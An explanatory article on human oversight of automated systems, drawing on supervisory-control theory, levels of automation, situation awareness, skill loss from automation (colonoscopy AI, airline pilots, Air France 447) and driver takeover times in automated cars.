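# Why human input to automated decisions is often poor, late or irrelevant

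## How people enter an automated decision loop, and what makes their input useful

In an automated decision process, a machine takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out with little help from a person. Autopilots, chemical plant controllers and AI agents all work this way. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little direction between the steps. Most of these processes still include people. A pilot watches the autopilot, a plant operator approves a change that the controller has proposed, and the user of an AI agent gets requests to allow or refuse its next action. These people are meant to catch errors, handle cases that the designers did not foresee and answer for the result. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

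These people's input is often poor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework for human oversight that draws on psychology, law and computer science. They note that overseers can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and add their own errors and biases. They consider the most critical failure to be a design that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

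### The loop and its points of entry

A decision loop is a cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. For example, two liquids in a chemical plant's reactor give off heat as they react, and a controller holds the temperature steady by opening and closing a valve on the cooling water. The controller reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the target and works out how fast the temperature is rising. It then chooses a new valve position, and a motor turns the valve. Some minutes later the thermometer shows the effect, and that reading starts the next round.

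The return path makes this a loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from the everyday sense of keeping a colleague "in the loop", which only means keeping them informed. An operator who receives every temperature reading but cannot influence the valve is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

An operator can enter the cycle at seven points. First, the operator can set the goal, which includes the target temperature and the limit that the reactor must never exceed. The operator can also tell the controller something that no sensor detects, for example that a fitter has shut off a pump. If the controller lists several remedies, the operator can choose one, and if it proposes only one, the operator can approve it. If the controller acts by default, the operator can veto the action before it starts, or take over and turn the valve by hand. Finally, the operator can review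 the log, which affects only later rounds.

One crew can hold several of these positions at once. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, describe a satellite whose software repairs its own faults without the ground crew's approval but needs that approval for its mission plans. At the next lower level of autonomy, the crew must approve the repairs as well.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

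Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank studied it in remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Nobody could yet build a robot that could work alone on the seabed, so they proposed that a person hand tasks to the machine and then monitor it. The strict definition comes from *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984). The supervisor sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and motors. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and send back summaries.

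Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the experience. Feedback runs through these steps at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once, interventions lead to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons take the longest to reach the next plan. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts six steps because he treats diagnosing a problem as separate from intervening.

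Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the closing doors. The operator can see everything that matters to the decision, but the supervisor of a large plant cannot. They say that such a supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. This limit is inherent in supervising through summaries, which spare the supervisor detail that a good intervention sometimes needs.

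Sheridan and Verplank also ranked the ways of dividing a decision between person and computer on a ten-level scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) adopted a version that runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone |
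| 2 | Lists the full set of options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accept or reject it, and act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Respond to the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask, then respond |
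| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | Respond if a report comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing while it runs |

Parasuraman and colleagues then divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The reactor's controller may gather its readings without human help and yet be at level 5 for choosing the valve position. The degree of automation is how much of the four stages, taken together, the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so an operator who moves from level 4 to level 7 has the new job of watching the machine.

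Similar scales now exist for cars, aircraft, drones and surgical robots. Baker and Phillips compared several and found that none deals explicitly with the complexity of the system, its surroundings or its task. The levels on these scales specify who decides, but not how hard it is for a person to follow what the machine is doing.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines these phrases most precisely. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. On the ten-level scale, the change from in the loop to on the loop comes between levels 5 and 6, though the numbering makes it look like just another small step. The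 difference matters in practice when the person does nothing. If the operator has left the room, the valve change is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, one driver influences different decisions in different ways. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or object, but the driver may be able to set beforehand how sensitive the brakes should be. Baum and Laux count this as a third kind of influence, which applies to a whole class of decisions.

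Other writers use these terms differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to AI agents that make routine decisions themselves and call on people for exceptions, which many would call "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and therefore learns late of harm to an individual. In driving research, the terms describe the driver's attention as well as the car's design. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports definitions by Merat and colleagues under which a driver who steers and monitors is in the loop, one who only monitors is on it, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of it. Under these definitions, a driver absorbed in a phone is out of the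 loop even if the car would respond immediately to the steering wheel.

Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which loop the speaker means. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card from a British defence research project, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then flies to the area, finds the target with its own radar and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop that ends with the launch but not in the one that guides the missile.

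### Three tests of a human input

Knowing a person's position in the loop is not enough to judge their input. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that regulators may expect many different things of a person in the loop, and warn against adding one carelessly. Three tests apply to each input, whatever the person's role.

The first criterion is quality, meaning whether the input is correct. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues. This search can fail because a cue never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer misses or misreads it. When the input is a value judgement rather than a fact, "correct" means faithful to the standards the person is there to apply.

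Input is timely if it arrives after the relevant facts are known and while it can still change the outcome. Neither condition depends on elapsed time alone. Baum and Laux note that a reviewer who checks a batch of decisions long after the machine made them is still in time if the decisions have not yet taken effect. But the time available does limit what kind of input makes sense. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval by a person for discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. This is too strong for current products, because designers do build agents that ask their users for approval during operation, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out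 of the Loop* (2026) notes. The claim is more plausible if it means that people cannot approve every action with care.

The last test is pertinence, which is how far an input bears on the decision and adds information, values or authority that the machine lacks. The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) states a related rule from decision analysis, that information is not worth gathering if the decision maker would make the same choice whatever it showed. The judge in an example from Baum and Laux adds something by weighing a computed risk score against legal reasoning and knowledge of the particular case. A person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judgement is a gate in the causal sense, but Baum and Laux deny that this makes the person an overseer. Authority fits the test less neatly, because a signature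 can be legally necessary and still add nothing to the choice.

An input can pass all three tests and still have no effect if the operator lacks the permission or the controls to act on it. Gaube and colleagues list permission and controls as separate preconditions for intervention.

### The tests at work in a chemical plant

Suppose the reactor is at 80 °C at 14:00 and gains one degree a minute. At 95 °C the plant loses the batch. The two remedies, opening the cooling valve and cutting the feed of one liquid, each take five minutes to work, so 14:10 is the last useful moment to act. At 14:02 the controller proposes opening the valve and waits for the operator's approval. It has no sensor on the cooling-water pump. The operator phones the pump house, learns that the pump has stopped, refuses the valve change and cuts the feed at 14:05. The operator's input passes all three tests.

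On another day, the pump house reports that pump 2 has stopped. The operator thinks pump 2 serves this reactor and cuts the feed at 14:05, but pump 1 serves it and is still running. The operator's input is timely and concerns something the controller cannot sense, but its quality is poor because the operator has confused the two pumps.

Suppose instead that the pump house answers the phone at 14:12. The operator correctly learns that the right pump has stopped and cuts the feed, but two minutes too late to save the batch. The temperature had kept rising while the controller waited for the operator's answer. Input can also come too early. An operator who approves all valve changes for the rest of the shift at 13:30 may be making a sound decision given what is known then, but if the pump stops at 13:50, the approval will not have taken that into account.

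In an example of the third failure, irrelevant input, the pump is running normally. The operator looks at the reading the controller has already used, applies the same rule, and approves at 14:03. The approval is correct and prompt but irrelevant, because the valve would have opened to the same position without it. A correct and prompt remark about a leak in another building would be more obviously irrelevant.

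Some invented figures show how the tests interact. Suppose a lost batch costs $200,000, cutting the feed costs $5,000, and the pump is out on 1% of such occasions. Without a phone call, opening the valve costs 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 on average, against $5,000 for cutting the feed, so opening the valve is the better choice. With a reliable call, the operator cuts the feed only when the pump is out, which costs 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 on average, so the call is worth $2,000 − $50 = $1,950.

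Checking the thermometer again is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the odds that the pump has stopped. Calling the operator after 14:10 is also worth nothing, because neither remedy can work by then. Operator errors reduce the call's value more gradually. If the operator mistakes a running pump for a stopped one on a share *p* of ordinary occasions, the false alarms cost 0.99 × *p* × $5,000 on average, which cancels the call's $1,950 value when *p* reaches about 39%. When a missed failure costs so much more than a false alarm, even a rather unreliable operator is worth consulting, as long as the operator knows something the controller does not and answers in time.

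There are four possible explanations for why human input often fails in practice. Automation may erode operators' skills and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The loop may run faster than people can respond. People may stop checking a machine that is usually right. Finally, people may add little to what the machine already provides. All four can apply at once in the same control room.

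## The view that automation costs operators their awareness and skill

People who must take over a task from automation, for example in an emergency, may do it more slowly or less well than people who have been doing it by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines, gave the best-known explanation. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley attributes the problem to lost situation awareness and lost skill. A pilot can lose either without the other, and so may fly well but not know there is a mountain ahead, or see the mountain but mishandle the climb.

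The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) lists lowered situation awareness among five challenges that emerged from about four decades of research and experience with automation. Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, signed the foreword, so the report shows how influential this explanation had become but does not independently confirm it.

### What situation awareness is and how to measure it

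In 1988 Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the things around you that matter, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In the example of the reactor that gains one degree a minute and loses its batch at 95 °C, an operator perceives the situation by reading 80 °C on the thermometer and seeing that the cooling valve is wide open. The operator comprehends it by realising that the temperature is rising despite the open valve, so the cooling water has probably stopped. The operator projects it by working out that the batch has fifteen minutes left and that any remedy takes five minutes to work.

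In Endsley's theory, a mental model of the process links these steps. Experienced operators use the model to know where to look and to match what they see to a familiar pattern almost at once. Novices have to piece the situation together in working memory, which holds very little. An operator with a poor mental model can look at the right dial and still draw the wrong conclusion. Operators also alternate between looking for what their current goal requires and reacting to cues, such as a flashing light or an odd reading, that change the goal.

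Endsley measures all this with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While operators work in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment they cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions they must answer from memory. For the reactor, the questions might be what the temperature is, whether the cooling is keeping up with the heat, and whether the batch will reach its limit in the next ten minutes. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record and then restarts the simulation. The score therefore does not depend on how aware the operators feel or whether the session ends well.

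Endsley used pilots in simulated air combat to test whether stopping a task to ask questions disrupts it, and whether people forget the answers during the questioning. The interruptions did not measurably change how the pilots fought, and their answers got no worse over the first five or six minutes of a freeze. SAGAT's blank screens are harder to defend, because they make it a test of memory. An operator who knows exactly which dial to check has little reason to memorise the number on it, but SAGAT scores a forgotten number as a lack of awareness. Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative that leaves the screens on and times how quickly people answer. Neither method works well for real emergencies, so nearly all direct measurements of awareness come from simulators.

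### How automation weakens awareness

Endsley gives several reasons why awareness falls when a machine takes over, one of which is that people monitor badly. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. People may also look less often because they trust the machine, a separate explanation with its own evidence.

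Automation also changes the feedback that operators get. Someone who adjusts a cooling valve by hand can notice that it has to open further every hour to hold the same temperature, which means the cooling is probably failing. A controller makes the same adjustments without anyone noticing, and the thermometer stays at its target until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge describes this as camouflage, because the controller counteracts the changes that would have warned the operator. An operator could watch the thermometer carefully all day and still learn of the fault too late, which from outside would look the same as poor monitoring.

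Endsley came to put the most emphasis on the shift from active to passive processing as a reason operators lose awareness. Someone watching a machine decide can see the same facts as someone making the decision, without having to gather them, relate them to each other or think about the consequences. In the same way, a passenger may have seen a route many times and still be unable to drive it. Bainbridge also worries that displays which make everything easy to take in could leave the operator knowing less about the plant, because memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have had to work on its meaning.

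Bainbridge had also described what passive operators lack, some years before "situation awareness" became the usual name for it. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind predictions and decisions that they have already worked out and expect to need, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from automation in a hurry does not have time to do this.

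### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their subjects made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, gave each group a different amount of help. On the ten-level scale, the groups worked at roughly level 1 (no help), 4 (recommendations), 5 (consent), 6 (veto) and 10 (full automation).

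In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, subjects who had been relying on an expert system took longer to reach a decision after it failed than those who had been deciding for themselves. Endsley and Kiris also questioned the subjects about the situation. Comprehension was lower under automation, and lowest under full automation, but perception was not. The subjects who had used automation knew the basic facts of the journey about as well as the manual group did, but they had not worked out what those facts meant for their decision.

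This pattern is the main reason to attribute the delay to passive processing. If the subjects had stopped paying attention, their perception scores should have fallen too. Changed feedback is also an unlikely cause if they still had the basic information. Skill loss can hardly explain the delay either, because a single laboratory session is too short to forget how to choose a route. The better results at the intermediate levels suggested that some involvement in each decision protects comprehension, which gave designers a reason to stop short of full automation.

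But the experiment varied only how much control people had, and measured their awareness. Awareness fell and decisions slowed in the same groups, which does not prove that one caused the other. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young showing that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch. That delay could slow the first decisions after a failure, however well the person understood the situation.

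*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) split a fast-moving control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and tested thirty people on ten ways of dividing these jobs between person and computer. In normal conditions, people performed best when the computer implemented their choices, but they then recovered less well when the automation failed. According to Endsley's lecture, recovery was slowest when people could queue up tasks for the computer in advance. Presumably their attention was on the queue, or on nothing in particular, while the computer worked through it.

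Situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, contrary to what the 1995 result would suggest, and workload was lower. Handing over a decision apparently frees some attention for the rest of the task, and in this case the gain outweighed whatever people lost by not choosing. Whether automation lowers awareness therefore depends on which part of the work the machine takes and what people do with the time it frees.

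### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is a real-world example of a sudden takeover from automation. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, described the sequence in its final report (2012). On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

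The airspeed readings disagreed for less than a minute. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Recovery required lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

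Much of this fits Endsley's account. The crew noticed at once that they had lost their speed readings and could see they were losing altitude. According to the BEA, they never understood that the aircraft had stalled, which is a failure of comprehension. Skill was also a problem, because neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The first control movements were too large for the thin air.

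The cockpit also gave the crew misleading signals. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A crew that had been flying by hand all night might also have struggled with that. The BEA also reviewed earlier flights on which crews of similar Airbus aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Those crews had been supervising the same kind of automation, so any harm it had done to their awareness and skill was not enough to cause a crash without the other things that went wrong on flight 447.

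### The task left for emergencies

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of those they could not work out how to automate. Taking over in an emergency is usually one of these. The operator therefore no longer practises the skill of control in ordinary conditions, but is still responsible for taking over when conditions are worst.

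Operators first lose their skill at controlling the plant by hand. An experienced process operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots repeatedly. According to Bainbridge, the judgement of how much to adjust and when fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does, and if the temperature swings, cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too big. Each wrong correction also needs another to cancel it, which adds work when the operator is busiest.

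Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this experience, because students without practice have nothing to connect the theory to. The first operators of an automated plant usually ran it by hand beforehand, so the plant may work well for years because of skills that their successors will never acquire. A company that judged its automation by those first years would overestimate how well it will work under later operators.

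Automation can remove most of an operator's practice. Suppose one operator handles all of a plant's 200 disturbances a year, of which 190 are routine. If a new controller takes over the routine ones, the operator gets 95% less practice, and the ten remaining cases are all hard. The operator's success rate will then fall even if the operator has forgotten nothing, because the easy cases have gone. A fair test of skill loss therefore has to compare the same kind of case before and after automation.

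Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Operators can feel the loss of skill themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### Evidence of skill loss

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares similar cases to test what happens when doctors who have got used to this help work without it.

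Four Polish centres had introduced such a system in late 2021 in a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system in place. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. On the days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, so the doctors did no better with AI than they had done alone a few months earlier, and possibly a little worse.

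However, the study did not assign the "before" and "after" periods at random, and more than the AI changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each examination lasted. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest drops, which would be expected if some of those high rates were luck. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also urged caution about blaming AI alone, in comments published with Science Media Centre Spain's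 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Even if the AI did cause the drop, "skill loss" may be the wrong name for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skill of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. That is a fair answer to one objection, but it also makes it less likely that the doctors lost skill built over decades in the same few months. The researchers themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may still be fully able to search without one.

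A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a quicker measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

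| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues note that when the Polish doctors did their unaided procedures, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary and disappear once people know they will not have AI help.

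The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the detection rate after the AI was removed runs from about 23% to 31%, so the study could have missed a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Inexperienced doctors also improve with practice, which could hide some harm from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

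Bainbridge's prediction about later generations has had even less testing. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. That is the opposite of what Bainbridge would expect, but the study had only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

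AI-assisted colonoscopy is a mild form of automation, since the endoscopist still steers the camera and searches the bowel while the AI only points out possible polyps. Airline pilots are closer to the people Bainbridge had in mind, because the autopilot does most of their flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

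This supports Bainbridge's argument about diagnostic skill better than her argument about manual skill. Well-learned movements seem to survive long periods of disuse, at least in pilots, while the ability to work out what is going on is more fragile. This difference also makes lost skill harder to separate from lost awareness, because a pilot who is out of practice at diagnosing failures will understand an emergency poorly even after paying close attention throughout the flight.

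### Is "loss of awareness" an explanation?

Some researchers think that situation awareness explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel argue in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms like "situation awareness" and "complacency" are folk models, everyday labels that sound scientific. For example, an investigator says that a crew made a mistake because they lost situation awareness, then cites the mistake as evidence that they lost it. This replaces one broad label with another, whereas a real explanation would break the event down into smaller things that someone could measure. Dekker and Hollnagel add that no evidence could refute claims of this kind, and that people stretch the terms to situations far from the original research.

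They have a good case against many accident statistics. In the same lecture, Endsley reports that problems with situation awareness were a major cause of 88% of the airline accidents associated with human error in a review covering 1989 to 1992. Reviewers who already know that an aircraft hit a hill will naturally conclude that its crew did not know about the hill. Saying that the crew of Flight 447 lost situation awareness labels the problem but adds little to the BEA's findings about the missed procedure, the missing training and the warning that stopped. Airlines and manufacturers can also use those findings to decide what to change. Overuse is a real danger too, because the concept has spread so far. *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2008) reviewed Endsley's original papers on the concept's theory and measurement and found that others had since applied it to training, error analysis and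 design.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had earlier proposed the four stages of automation, replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argue that awareness is distinct from performance because awareness is knowing the state of the world, while performance also depends on what people decide to do and how well they do it. A crew can understand an emergency and still choose badly, and a driver who is not aware of the road can arrive safely because the car made no mistakes. Experimenters can also test awareness by checking a person's answers against the actual state of the simulator. The theory makes testable predictions, for example that people with poor awareness will cope in routine conditions but do badly when something unexpected happens.

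The experiments support treating situation awareness as distinct from performance. SAGAT measures awareness by asking questions at a moment chosen in advance, so researchers don't have to infer awareness from mistakes. In the 1999 experiment, automated selection raised awareness but improved performance only slightly. In the 1995 experiment, comprehension fell but perception did not. These results would not be possible if "loss of awareness" were just a synonym for bad performance. Some accident investigations do use the concept in a circular way, but the concept itself is not circular.

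It is harder to tell whether low awareness causes slow takeovers, because in the 1995 experiment the people who understood the situation least had also done the least decision-making. An experiment could separate the two factors by giving all operators the same automation and briefing half of them on the situation just before the automation fails. If the briefed operators took over no faster than the rest, something else would have to be causing the delay, such as the switch from watching to acting.

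## The view that the loop runs faster than people can answer

An operator can be alert, skilled and right about the facts, and still do harm because the process has changed by the time they act. People who favour this explanation can accept that automation lowers awareness, but argue that awareness usually returns once a person has had time to look around, and that losing it is dangerous mainly in processes that do not allow that time.

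### Late and early input

Every input is based on the state of the process when the operator last checked it, but takes effect later, because a sensor has to report, a person has to notice and decide, and a valve or a brake has to move. The error is roughly this delay multiplied by the speed at which the process changes, so whether a person is fast enough depends on the process. In the reactor that gains one degree a minute, a decision that takes three seconds is out of date by a twentieth of a degree. A car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres in the same three seconds, so a driver who decides to move into a gap may find another car in it.

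The risk of early input grows with the time between the decision and the action. Suppose the reactor's cooling pump fails at random, once in 100 hours on average. If the operator approves a valve change one minute before the valve moves, the chance that the pump fails in between is about 0.02%, compared with about 8% if the operator approves it eight hours ahead.

People can stay involved in a loop that is too fast for them by deciding in advance, but circumstances may change before the controller acts on their decision. The operator can reduce this risk by attaching a condition, such as approving the valve change unless the pump has stopped. However, the controller can only apply conditions it can detect, and in this example it has no sensor on the pump.

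### How old information causes overshoot

A late correction can also create a new error. Suppose an operator has to hold a tank of water at 60 °C, and it is at 64 °C. Once a minute, the operator changes the temperature by exactly the amount that the display says it is off. If the display is up to date, one correction of −4 °C is enough. If the display is a minute behind, this happens:

| Minute | Actual temperature | Displayed temperature | Correction |
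|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 °C | 64 °C | −4 °C |
| 1 | 60 °C | 64 °C | −4 °C |
| 2 | 56 °C | 60 °C | none |
| 3 | 56 °C | 56 °C | +4 °C |
| 4 | 60 °C | 56 °C | +4 °C |
| 5 | 64 °C | 60 °C | none |
| 6 | 64 °C | 64 °C | −4 °C |

At minute 1 the tank has reached its target, but the display is a minute behind, so the operator still sees 64 °C and cools the tank again. Each correction would have been right a minute earlier, but the tank never settles. If the display is two minutes behind, the swings grow, first down to 52 °C and then up to 76 °C.

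Smaller corrections stop the swings. With the one-minute delay, an operator who removes a quarter of the displayed error each time never overshoots, but the tank is still at 60.75 °C after four minutes. A fast process may not allow such a slow response. Experienced operators can do better by remembering corrections that the display does not show yet, but someone who has just taken over may not know what the automation did in the last few minutes.

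Delay has the same effect on machines. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a field study of seven commercial cruise control systems that adjust a car's speed to the car in front. All seven amplified disturbances, so a slight slowdown at the head of a line of such cars would grow towards the back.

### How long drivers take to respond

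Much of the evidence on how quickly people can take over comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The paper measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

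The studies that compared two conditions directly give an idea of what makes the difference.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
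| Request by sound or vibration, not only by a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, which complicates the argument that people can't respond fast enough. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so the average response time of 2.72 seconds is not the limit of human speed.

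The average isn't a safe allowance either, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the average leaves out anyone who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British study of 87 people in two simulators, found average times of about 3 to 5 seconds, depending on what people had been doing. Individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds, and the slowest person had been reading a magazine. British rules for automated lane keeping give drivers 10 seconds, although the researchers had not told the participants about that limit.

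*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and recommends that cars predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In ten studies that suggested a suitable time allowance, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the suggested allowance was 6.00 seconds longer. Allowing much more time can make things worse. The review cites Huang and Pitts's warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

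### Why control returns before understanding

A driver who has started to steer may not yet know what is going on. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people in a simulator. Some of them read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h. After the takeover request, 90% of the highly distracted drivers had reached each step within the following times:

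| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

By these figures, a driver could be in control for 4 to 8 seconds before checking what is behind the car and how fast it is going. At 120 km/h, the car travels 130 to 270 metres in that time. The times are longer than the averages from Zhang and colleagues partly because they are when nearly all drivers had finished, not when the typical driver had.

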